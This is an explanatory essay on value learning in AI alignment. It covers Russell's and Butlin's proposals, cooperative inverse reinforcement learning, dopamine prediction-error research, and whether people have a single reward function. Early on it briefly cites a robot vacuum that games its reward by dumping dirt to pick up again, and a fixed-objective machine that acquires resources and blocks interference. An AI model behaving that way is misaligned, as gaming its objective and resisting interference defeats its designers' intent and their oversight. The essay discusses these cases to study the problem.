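# Whether AI should learn human values or human reward functions

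## What does it mean for an AI to learn what people value?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue aims that are good for people, or at least the aims people intended. Value learning is one approach. Designers build a system to infer what people value from evidence, such as what they do and say, and then to promote the values it has inferred, rather than giving it a fixed objective.

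The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that telling an AI to learn human values leaves open what it should learn, because people value things in several different ways. They make choices, state preferences and have desires, some of which they endorse and some of which they regret. If human brains learn from reward, people also have reward functions, which shape what they come to want. The phrase "human values" covers all of these, so designers have to choose an alignment target, which is the particular thing about people that the AI is to learn and promote.

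### The proposal

The best-known case for value learning is *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimizes for it, because people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly outside board games and other artificial settings. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up can earn the most by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. Such errors become more dangerous as machines become more capable, because a machine can better achieve a fixed objective by acquiring resources and blocking anyone who might interfere.

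Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates the three principles that the book puts in place of the standard model:

1. The machine has a single aim, which is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out unsure what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from how they behave.

Most of the safety benefit comes from the machine's uncertainty about what a person wants. That uncertainty gives it a reason to ask her and to avoid changing things whose value to her is unclear. The machine also has a reason to let her switch it off, because her trying to do so is evidence that it has got something wrong.

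*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already formalized the idea as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same payoff, which is determined by the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over what they might be and updates it by watching her.

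In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The payoff from making *p* paperclips and *q* staples is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the human favours paperclips. She moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 to her whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above about 0.56. So a robot whose best estimate of θ is 0.5 makes 50 of each.

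Now suppose that θ is 0.52. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two paperclips. A robot that assumes she is simply maximizing the value of those items infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, takes the midpoint, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. She would have done better to make one paperclip and one staple. Her own items would be worth 0.04 less, but they would show the robot that she is nearly indifferent, and a robot that understood the signal would make 50 of each. What the robot should infer from her choice therefore depends on whether she is working or teaching. Inferring preferences from behaviour always requires an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour.

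### Four ways of valuing something

In the paperclip game a single number settles what the human values. People are messier. On a poster for his paper, Butlin sorts the ways in which they treat things as valuable into four classes:

- Choices and dispositions to choose. Someone picks tea over coffee, or would pick it whenever both were on offer.
- Evaluative attitudes, which include desires, intentions, comparative judgments and beliefs about what is good. Someone wants a holiday, or believes that honesty matters.
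- Subpersonal evaluative representations. These are estimates of how good an action or outcome is that some system in the brain computes and uses, whether or not the person is aware of them.
- Dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable in cognition. A disposition to take pleasure in sweet things is one. A human reward function is another: in Butlin's definition, an innate disposition to treat stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning.

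Butlin classifies Russell's "preferences" as dispositions to choose. That is a fair reading, but Russell's principles treat behaviour as the source of information about preferences, which suggests that preferences underlie behaviour. Russell also allows that people may not know their own preferences. Such preferences could fit more than one of Butlin's classes, depending on the details.

All this concerns a single person. An AI that serves the public would also have to combine many people's values, which Russell lists as an open problem for his approach. It would still need to know which of each person's values to combine.

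### How reinforcement learning works

Subpersonal value estimates and reward functions are both ideas from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a learner works out which actions to take from a signal that scores outcomes as better or worse. The learner has to find out by trying different actions, because nobody tells it which one is correct.

A commuter in a new town passes two cafés each morning. The *state* is her situation, such as standing at the corner between them. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left or right. The *reward* is a number that scores what she gets, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers to states or outcomes. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing an action in each state.

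Reward arrives only once she drinks the coffee, so at the corner she has to go by a forecast. The *value function* provides it. It is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, and despite the name it is a much narrower thing than "human values". The simplest rule for learning it is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current estimate, r is the reward she has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the *prediction error*, which is positive when the reward is higher than the estimate and negative when it is lower. Say her estimate for the left-hand café is 2, the coffee there scores 10, and α is 0.1. The prediction error is 8, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8. After a second cup of the same quality it is 3.52, and after twenty cups it is about 9. By then the error is small and the estimate hardly moves. If the café switches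 to worse beans and the coffee scores 0, the error becomes about −9 and the estimate starts to fall.

Often the reward is several steps away. A fuller version of the rule deals with this by counting the value of the next state as part of the outcome:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state she has just left and s′ is the one she has just entered. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. There is no coffee at the street corner, so r is 0 there. But if the corner leads to a café with a value of 9, and γ is 0.9, the prediction error at the corner is 8.1 and the corner's value rises from 0 to 0.81. Over many mornings, value spreads backwards from the coffee to the café door, the corner and the tram stop, so she ends up with high estimates for places where she has never received a reward.

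A change in the reward function will, with enough experience, change the estimates that depend on it, but the estimates can be wrong or out of date even when the reward function hasn't changed. This makes the reward function attractive as an alignment target. Butlin describes it as a person's most fundamental values, in the sense that she learns her other values from it and might have learned different ones in different circumstances.

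### The smoker

A woman who smokes might buy a pack of cigarettes most days but say she wants to quit. She might crave a cigarette several times a day though she no longer much enjoys smoking, while the nicotine in each one still reinforces the habits and cues that lead to the next. It isn't contradictory or unusual for all of this to be true of the same person.

Now give her an AI assistant whose job is to find out what she values and promote it.

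| What the assistant treats as her values | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her choices: she buys cigarettes | Keeps her supplied and looks for a lower price |
| Her stated preference: she says she wants to quit | Cancels the order and books an appointment at a stop-smoking clinic |
| Her craving | Brings a cigarette whenever the craving peaks, and does nothing about smoking in between |
| Her enjoyment: she gets little from smoking | Drops cigarettes and looks for something she would enjoy more |
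| What reinforces her learning: nicotine | Keeps the nicotine coming, by cigarette or by any other route that reinforces as strongly |

The assistant cannot do all five. Averaging them would not work either, because cancelling half the order serves neither the woman who wants to quit nor the one who wants her cigarettes.

Better inference might remove the conflict if she has a single set of preferences and the purchases and the craving are just noisy evidence about it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) discuss a similar person, who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. They warn that a model could predict such a person's choices well and still miss what she values. They propose building false beliefs and temptation into the model, so that it can attribute a purchase to momentary weakness.

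This helps only if the designer has already decided which part of the smoker's behaviour is the mistake. Her purchases are consistent with her valuing quitting but repeatedly giving in, and also with her being content to smoke and talking about quitting to please her doctor. More evidence, such as whether she ever pays to make cigarettes harder to get, might show which explanation is right. But suppose the assistant had complete information about her purchases, cravings and brain. It would then know that she wants to quit and that nicotine reinforces her learning, but it would still need a reason to act on one fact rather than the other.

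Addiction is a useful example because the five readings of what a person values differ more than usual. When someone buys apples, likes apples and says so, the readings mostly match, and an assistant could use any of them without anyone noticing the difference.

### Serving a reward function and having one

Butlin's question about alignment targets concerns an AI that models a person's reward function and uses the model to serve her. A different proposal, which sounds similar, is for designers to give an AI a human-like reward function of its own to learn from.

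Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee to distinguish learning what a person wants from coming to want it oneself. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The robot in their game shares the human's payoff, but this doesn't make it want coffee for itself. The payoff is high when she gets her coffee, and a cup in the robot's gripper is worth nothing unless it is on its way to her. Similarly, an assistant that serves the smoker might represent nicotine as something that reinforces her learning, but her smoking would not reinforce the assistant's own learning unless its designers had arranged for that too.

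To serve someone in this way, an AI has to work out what she values even when her present habits don't reflect it. Methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour usually assume that the person already acts more or less optimally. The commuter in her first week does not, and may be walking to the worse café. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer the reward function of someone who is still learning how to satisfy it. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

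Designers could instead give an AI its own human-like reward function. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes looks to the human brain for ideas about what such a function might contain. He thinks innate drives behind sociality, morality and norm-following are a central part of the brain's reward system. The designers need a design that produces good behaviour, but they do not need to know any particular person's reward function. If the smoker turned out to have no single reward function, that would be a much bigger problem for an assistant trying to serve her reward function than for these designers.

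### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

Value alignment researchers seldom say which of these things they want AI to learn. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four heavily cited alignment papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which value alignment is a central concern. Two team members reviewed each paper using a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, and 91% do not specify whose values they mean. Preferences serve as a proxy for values in 82% of the papers, while only 9% use principles instead.

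A "preference" in this literature is often just a rater's judgment that one of two responses to a prompt is better. The rater may be a person or another language model. In Butlin's terms, this is a choice, or at most a comparative judgment, which is very different from a desire and even more different from a reward function.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Pairs of readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but their average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.22. Kappa runs low when most answers are the same, so agreement was better than that score suggests, but the 79% is still a rough figure. The readers agreed more often, about 86% of the time, on whether a paper works with preferences or principles. But the sample was likely to favor preferences, because three of the four starting papers have "human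 preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and papers that cite them are likely to be about preferences too.

Other work suggests the same, though. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a review of over 400 papers, reports that the field lacks clear definitions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues judge that the preference-based approach dominates both the theory and practice of alignment.

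Some researchers leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who assume that aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe does not require first solving the hard philosophical questions about human values. They may be right, but avoiding catastrophe is a minimal standard. Meeting it does not help an assistant when the smoker asks it on Monday to help her quit and on Thursday to order her usual pack.

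## What is a human reward function, and does a person have just one?

In reinforcement learning, a reward function has two roles. It defines optimal behaviour, because the best policy is by definition the one that collects the most reward over time. It also describes the feedback the learner receives. The two roles are compatible in a program that plays Go. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how the designers of DeepMind's Go program gave it +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every other step. The program learned from those numbers, and the designers wanted it to maximize them.

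Nobody designed people's rewards to be good for them. Nicotine reinforces smoking, but few would say that a smoker behaves best when she takes in as much nicotine as she can. Butlin defines the human reward function only by its role as feedback in learning. On this definition, facts about a person's reward function are facts about how her brain learns, and they don't settle whether getting what the function rewards would be good for her.

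Even the feedback role has to be adjusted to fit people. A Go program receives its reward as a number, but the commuter at the café receives a hot, bitter liquid, and her brain has to work out how good it is. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. In the theory, reward comes from the environment, but an apple or an embrace reaches the brain as ordinary sensation, without a reward value. Butlin's definition therefore places the reward function inside the person, as a disposition to treat stimuli as good or bad.

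### Innate and learned rewards

Butlin restricts the definition to the innate dispositions with which learning begins, because learned values also drive learning, as when the street corner's value spread to the tram stop. If the commuter's reward function included everything that drives her learning, it would include the street corner and would change whenever she moved house.

Butlin's examples of positive innate rewards are food, sex and some kinds of social interaction. His negative examples are injury and illness. People must learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships. Babies like sweet things, but a child has no disposition towards ice cream as such until she has eaten some and found that it is sweet. Similarly, a person might find friendly company rewarding from the start but have to learn that Anna is good company. Psychologists call innate rewards primary rewards.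 Secondary rewards get their value by association with other rewards, and money is the usual example.

It takes experiments to find out exactly what is innate. Some tastes, for example, seem to be rewarding in themselves, not just as signs of nourishment. Juechems and Summerfield cite older work in which hungry animals drank water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value, and animals went on eating after experimenters had put food directly into their stomachs.

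Some innate rewards may also be abstract. Butlin mentions a proposal that progress in learning is rewarding, which would help explain why people explore and play without outside incentives. If that is right, the reward function responds to changes in what the person can do or predict, as well as to things like sugar and pain.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best evidence that brains learn from reward in roughly the way the theory describes comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains with the prediction errors of a learning algorithm. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and it then received a drop of fruit juice.

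The algorithm's prediction error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), as in the café example. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, γ is 1.

- Before training, the light predicts nothing, so its value is 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 0 = 1. Most of the dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice.
- After several days of training, the light's value is 1. The light itself comes without warning, so the error at its onset is 1, and when the juice arrives as predicted the error is 1 − 1 = 0. The neurons now fired at the light and not at the juice.
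- If the monkey makes a mistake and gets no juice, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The neurons fired at the light and then fell below their resting rate at the moment when the juice was due, more than a second later.

A neuron that responded to pleasant things would have kept firing at the juice. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. They also fired at new stimuli for the first few presentations. They did not fire in the same way at unpleasant stimuli, such as puffs of air to the hand, so it remained unclear how the brain learns from punishment.

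These recordings showed a correlation. Later experiments used an effect called blocking to test whether the signal causes learning. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food and a sound is then added to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food no longer produces a prediction error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which researchers artificially stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Other researchers briefly silenced dopamine neurons, which had the same effect as a negative prediction error. *Dopamine reward prediction error coding* (Schultz, 2016) reports that most midbrain dopamine neurons in humans, monkeys and rodents signal reward prediction errors.

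Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also list results that the 1997 account can't explain. Dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of the same size. Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward at all, a finding that *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* supports. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original account "probably too simple", but they think an extended idea of prediction error can answer several of the objections.

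Other researchers would replace prediction-error learning with a different account. In a model that Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022, an animal that gets a reward looks back at the events before it, and dopamine marks which of them were probably causes. The mouse experiments in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* count against this model and fit prediction-error learning. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports further support for prediction-error learning from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, in data not yet peer-reviewed. When the researchers stimulated one type of neuron in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet, even in mice that had learned nothing yet. The delayed quiet phase in effect subtracts what has just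 happened from what is happening now, which is roughly what prediction-error learning requires.

The subtraction seems to be built in. Schultz and colleagues' model assumes that dopamine neurons have access to a measure of reward, the r in the formula, but doesn't explain how the brain produces it. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist who praised the new mouse work, told Mesa that this is still unclear. So the dopamine findings are good evidence that people learn from errors in predicting reward, but much weaker evidence that a single innate function determines what the reward is.

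### A hardwired steering system?

Some of that value must come from old and largely inborn circuits. Juechems and Summerfield have no doubt that dedicated mechanisms exist for basic drives such as hunger and fatigue. They note that the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, signals these needs to dopamine neurons and other parts of the reward system.

Steven Byrnes builds on this idea with a general theory that divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex and striatum, acquires nearly all of its content during a person's life. Genes largely fix the wiring of the steering system, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and supplies the rewards that train the learning system. If he is right, Butlin's reward function has a location in the brain, and neuroscientists could in principle work it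 out circuit by circuit.

Social rewards are harder to explain because a brainstem circuit can respond to sugar on the tongue but cannot by itself recognize a friend or an insult. Byrnes proposes that the learning system makes predictions and the steering system uses some of them as inputs. When the commuter's cortex recognizes that a colleague admires her work, this triggers an innate response. The reward function would be innate, but many of its inputs would be learned, so nobody could tell what rewards her socially without knowing how she understands her situation.

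This synthesis is contested. Neuroscientists disagree about how much structure the cortex has from the start, and the dopamine findings do not depend on such a sharp division. No one has shown in detail how the proposed circuits would produce something like pride or guilt.

### Habits and plans

Butlin doubts that people have a unique reward function mainly because they seem to learn values through several systems, and he cites a review by Daw and John O'Doherty. Two of these systems are habitual control and goal-directed control. Habitual control stores an estimate of how well an action has worked, such as turning left at a particular corner. Goal-directed control uses a model of the world to predict where an action leads and how good that outcome would be. If the café on the left closes for repairs, a commuter who plans her route turns right the first morning after she hears the news, while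 a commuter acting from habit keeps turning left until enough disappointments have lowered the estimate.

In 2011 Daw and colleagues published a task that separates the two. A participant first chooses between two symbols. The left symbol leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and for the right symbol these chances are reversed. On the coloured screen she makes another choice, which may win money, with odds that drift slowly. Suppose she chooses the left symbol, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. Habitual learning makes her more likely to choose the left symbol again, since she just won after choosing it. Planning makes her more likely to choose the right symbol, which leads to the blue screen more often. Participants' choices showed both influences.

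That is good evidence that people compute value in two ways, but not that they have two reward functions, because both computations in this task use the same reward, money. A person would have two reward functions only if her habitual and planning systems assigned different rewards to the same outcome, for example if her habitual system learned from the nicotine in a cigarette while her planning system gave it no weight. Butlin's objection is therefore only that people lack a unique reward function if the two systems use different ones.

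Dopamine research has made that possibility more plausible. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, several groups now explain the variety among dopamine neurons by proposing that the neurons carry several value functions in parallel. If these functions learn from different rewards, such as food and water, then a person has a set of reward functions and some way of weighing them. If the weights were fixed, this would make little practical difference, because a weighted sum of reward functions is itself a reward function. But the weights change with the animal's needs, since a thirsty animal values water more, relative to food, than a hungry one does.

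### Hunger and thirst

Schultz and colleagues had already noticed the difficulty. With only a single, undifferentiated error signal, they warned, an animal might learn to approach food when it is actually thirsty. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's model of reward, which Juechems and Summerfield describe, deals with this by deriving reward from the state of the body. The body has a desired level, or setpoint, for each need. The distance from the setpoints combines all the gaps, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it shrinks that distance:

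R = (distance before) − (distance after)

Suppose the commuter is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food, and distance is measured in a straight line. Her distance from the setpoint is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A glass of water that supplies 3 units would reduce it to √(1² + 3²), about 3.16, for a reward of 1.84. A snack that supplies 3 units of food would reduce it only to 4, for a reward of 1, so she drinks the water. A second glass would now take her 2 units past the setpoint for water and raise the distance to 3.61, for a reward of −0.44. The same snack would now have a reward of 2.16.

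A fixed rule can capture this if it takes into account the state of the commuter's body as well as the stimulus, which a list of rewarding things with fixed scores can't do. Modellers often build such a rule by treating hunger as part of the environment. Gershman (2025) notes in *Subjective functions* that this is always formally possible, because any model in which a learner's internal state changes what counts as reward can be rewritten as an ordinary model with a larger set of states. Bodily needs therefore don't give the commuter more than one reward function, but an AI would have to know how thirsty she is to work out the reward for a glass of water.

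Juechems and Summerfield accept that this treatment can work for hunger, but they find it harder to defend for other influences on value. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less to a committed vegetarian, and it seems strange to count moods and moral attitudes as parts of the external environment. A modeller could still add "is a vegetarian" to the list of states, but that makes it harder to call the reward function innate. The setpoint for water is plausibly innate, whereas nobody is innately vegetarian. If the score depends on a person's moral convictions, then much of what determines it is learned.

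They propose instead that people acquire new setpoints throughout life, for things like financial stability, moral worth or professional status. For example, once a student decides to become a lawyer, passing an exam is rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. In their account, the reward follows from the goal, whereas in standard reinforcement learning people adopt a goal because of the reward they expect from it.

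Their evidence for this is suggestive. In one brain-imaging study, people made a series of independent gambles, so their past winnings had no bearing on the best choice. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, still tracked their running total, as one would expect if the brain monitors where a person stands as well as what she has just received. In another study, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Activity in a neighbouring region tracked how far each choice evened up the numbers of the two animals, regardless of the total. But participants were paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of, which gave them a financial reason to care about balance. The study therefore falls short of what the theory needs, because it shows only that the brain can track distance from a goal that someone else has set.

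The theory also doesn't explain where goals come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, then it would be circular to explain the student's original choice of law by expected reward. Juechems and Summerfield admit this. They suggest that some goals grow out of simpler needs and others come from friends or advertising, and they think the process is probably partly arbitrary.

### Goals that turn neutral things into rewards

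Goals can change what counts as reward within minutes. In experiments reported in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer brought up "+1". In others, participants saw two abstract fractal images before each trial, one labelled the goal and the other the nongoal, and a correct answer brought up the goal image. The images had no history of reward, and the goal image could change from trial to trial.

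People still learned from goal images, though less efficiently than from points. Even when one image was the goal for a whole block, the 54 participants were less accurate than with points, probably by 3 to 10 percentage points. Their accuracy fell further as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four. Each trial still had only one goal to remember, so the extra difficulty came from keeping track of the whole set.

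A second experiment, with 51 participants, replaced the fractals with simple shapes. In some blocks, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified the goals. In others, participants had to combine shape, colour and fill. Every goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but people learned better when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people at first hold a goal in working memory and compare each outcome with it, but with practice replace the goal with a short rule, such as "filled means good", which they can apply automatically. The researchers call this rule a compressed reward function, though they leave open how the brain implements it.

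Molinaro and Collins argue that such outcomes form a third class, beside primary and secondary rewards, because they get their value from a person's current aims without needing a prior association with an established reward. They also cite earlier experiments in which learning from these outcomes engaged the brain's subcortical reward circuits. In an earlier paper, *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, they describe people as using personal goals to "hack" the definition of reward.

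These experiments are evidence against any view that the signals that teach people come only from a fixed list of stimuli and from things they have slowly learned to associate with that list. They are weaker evidence against Butlin's definition. The "+1" is an arbitrary sign that people have learned to treat as good, so the experiments compare an old convention with a new one. The participants had also agreed to do the task, and they could see from the goal image when they were getting it right. Success may be rewarding because it has usually brought approval, or because people are innately disposed to find it rewarding. On Butlin's definition, the rule "filled means good" would then be a learned value that affects later learning, like the street corner, even though the participants learned it from an instruction.

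If people have an innate disposition to find success rewarding, the innate function might contain a rule like "reaching whatever you are currently aiming at is good". Gershman writes the reward for such a learner as 1 when it reaches its goal state and 0 otherwise. This rule could be the same in everybody and never change, but you could predict almost nothing from it about what a particular person finds rewarding unless you also knew their goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) takes the stronger position that people and other animals typically have no ground-truth reward function, because their rewards depend on the goals they are pursuing at the moment.

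Gershman looks for something more stable behind the goals themselves. He suggests that a learner could choose its goals by expected prediction error, which works out as

U = V − V̂

V is the value the learner would actually get from pursuing a goal, and V̂ is the value it currently predicts. Suppose the commuter takes up crosswords on the tram. If an evening with a hard puzzle would be worth 10 to her and she expects 4, then U is 6 and the puzzle attracts her. Once she can reliably finish that kind of puzzle, she expects 10, U falls to 0, and she moves on to something harder. A learner that only maximized V would keep solving the same easy puzzle forever. Gershman points to a gambling study in which people's momentary happiness followed their recent prediction errors. That fits the proposal, but it doesn't show that people choose their goals this way. If they do, the rule a person uses to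 pick her rewards is the most basic fact about her motivation.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis concerns the role of reward in defining optimal behaviour, so it could be false and Butlin's definition could still describe something real. The brain might learn some things from innate rewards even if people's purposes did not amount to maximizing anything.

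The hypothesis has trouble accounting for people because they seek many things that don't substitute well for one another. Plenty of food does little for a thirsty person. Juechems and Summerfield argue that the brain represents such needs along separate dimensions and acts on the most pressing one. Many neuroeconomists, who study the brain's role in economic choices, think the brain converts the values of different options into a common currency. In support of this view, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to how valuable an offered drink is, whatever its taste. Anyone deciding between dinner and the theatre has to compare them somehow, but a brain could put two options on one scale when choosing and still learn about food and water from separate signals.

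The hypothesis also makes goals secondary. A student who purely maximized reward would have to choose a career by estimating the total reward of each possible future, and that search is too large to carry out. Juechems and Summerfield think it more realistic that she settles on law and then works towards it. People will even finish projects that they know will leave them worse off. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that consistency and completion are rewarding too, and can add another such term for each new counterexample. In the extreme case, a function that gives 1 for whatever the student did and 0 for everything else makes her a perfect maximizer. Such a function is only a modelling device, and an AI would learn nothing about her from it that it couldn't learn from her behaviour.

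### What is left of "the" human reward function

The evidence is strongest for the bodily part of the reward function. People have some innate rewards, among them food, water and avoiding injury, and they learn from errors in predicting them. Researchers disagree about how much else those rewards explain. The commuter's crossword is a useful test because finishing it meets no bodily need and earns her nothing.

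| View | What is left of the reward function | What an AI would need to know to predict that finishing the crossword will reward her |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's steering system | One innate function, with learned predictions among its inputs | Which innate drives the crossword engages, such as curiosity, and how she understands what she is doing |
| Separate systems with separate rewards, the possibility that Butlin raises | Several functions, none of which is *the* function | What each system scores, and which system is in control |
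| Keramati and Gutkin's bodily setpoints | One function of the stimulus and the state of the body | The model covers bodily needs, so it would need an extra source of reward |
| Learned setpoints, as Juechems and Summerfield propose | Innate setpoints for bodily needs, and beyond these only goals, from which reward follows | That finishing it is one of her goals, and how far she has got |
| Gershman's expected prediction error | A fixed rule for choosing goals | How much better it will go than she expects |

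The views also differ over how much an AI could learn about one person by studying others. If Byrnes is right, most people's reward functions are probably alike in outline, so an AI could learn much of what it needs to know about a stranger's reward function from research on a few thousand brains. If Juechems and Summerfield are right, the AI could learn about the stranger's thirst and fatigue from that research, but it would have to find out from her that she wants to finish the crossword, and ask again when she took up something else.

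## Why do people want things that do not reward them?

Even an AI that knew the commuter's reward function exactly could not deduce her wants from it. Her wants depend on learned estimates and on brain systems that react to cues, and either can make her wants differ from what rewards her. She may keep wanting something that no longer rewards her, or turn down something that would reward her if she tried it.

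### Estimates that lag

Learning takes time. Say the commuter has eaten the same almond pastry every morning for years, its reward is 1, and her estimate of it is also 1. Then the bakery changes the recipe and the reward drops to 0. Under the update rule from the café example, each pastry removes a fraction α of the remaining error, so after n pastries her estimate is

V = (1 − α)ⁿ

If the learning rate α is 0.1, her estimate is 0.9 after one pastry, 0.59 after five and about 0.35 after ten, and it takes 22 pastries to fall below 0.1. If α were 0.5, she would lose almost all interest within a week, but a single burnt pastry would also halve her estimate of a good bakery. Her estimates need to lag somewhat to keep her from overreacting to accidents.

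The estimate changes only when she eats a pastry. If she spends a year abroad, the rule predicts that she will come home wanting one as much as she did the day she left. An estimate that is too low can last even longer than one that is too high. If her first pastry is bad, she may go back to toast and never find out that the others are good.

All this describes habitual learning. Someone who plans can react faster, and psychologists test for planning with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a food, make the food less attractive in a separate setting, and then see whether the animal works less. In an experiment from *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for two different foods and then ate one of the foods until they had had enough of it. When they returned to the levers, they pressed less on the one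 that had produced that food. The levers delivered nothing at first, so the rats couldn't have learned this from getting the food again. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new value. Rats previously exposed to cocaine did the same.

This flexibility appears and then disappears with practice. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), Iguchi and colleagues trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats to press a lever for 2, 8 or 16 days, then let them fill up on the food they had been working for. Only the 8-day group pressed less afterwards. The 16-day rats had apparently formed a habit. The 2-day result is more surprising, because psychologists usually expect planning to come before habit.

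Planning can also lag, because it relies on a value for the outcome that may be out of date. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed that animals have to learn how good a food is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state, which they called incentive learning. In an experiment published in 1992 and described in *Animal emotion*, Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, and then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed more than the well-fed ones only if they had already eaten the new food while hungry.

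Thirst works the same way. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports an experiment in which hungry rats learned one action for food pellets and another for sugar water. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats did not switch towards the sugar water until they had drunk it while thirsty. Incentive learning also explains why filling up on a food changes a rat's behaviour at once in the devaluation test. As the rat eats, it learns that the food has lost its appeal.

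If people learn in the same way, the commuter's careful plans can be as outdated as her habits. When she takes up long-distance running, she may pack the sweet snacks she has always enjoyed and discover only by accident that she now much prefers salty ones.

None of this is a problem for the idea of reward. The pastry's reward is 0 from the day the recipe changes, and her desire for it reflects a prediction she formed before then. An assistant that knew her reward function would know she was making a mistake, and could reasonably suggest the toast on the eleventh morning.

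### Estimates that reach beyond experience

People also have to value things they have never tried, and they do it by generalizing from things they have tried. Someone who loved a two-week holiday on a small island may want to live on one. Her estimate was accurate for holidays, but she is now applying it to everyday life there, including winters.

Generalization can also make people avoid something that would reward them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a person who has never taken a highly addictive drug and refuses it because she does not want to become addicted. If she took it, her reward function would score it as good. But she judges plans with her learned value function, which scores the drug as bad because of everything she associates with addiction. She acts on this estimate, so she never takes the drug and never receives the reward that would change the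 estimate.

Some people go further and take medication to make an addiction less rewarding. Disulfiram makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, and naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids. Byrnes describes these people as in effect editing their reward functions to agree with their value functions. On Butlin's definition, this is only partly right. Disulfiram changes what alcohol does to the drinker's body, but not his innate dislike of nausea. Naltrexone comes closer to a real edit because it acts on the brain's response to opioids.

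However, the refusal might be consistent with the reward function. A value function estimates long-run reward, and addiction can be miserable. If the first dose is worth 10, each of the next hundred days is worth −1, and γ is 0.99 per day, then taking the drug is worth about −53 in total. Someone who refuses it for this reason has made a good forecast. The conflict would be real if a clinic guaranteed her a safe supply for life, with every dose as rewarding as the first. Accepting would then bring more reward than refusing, but many people would probably still say no.

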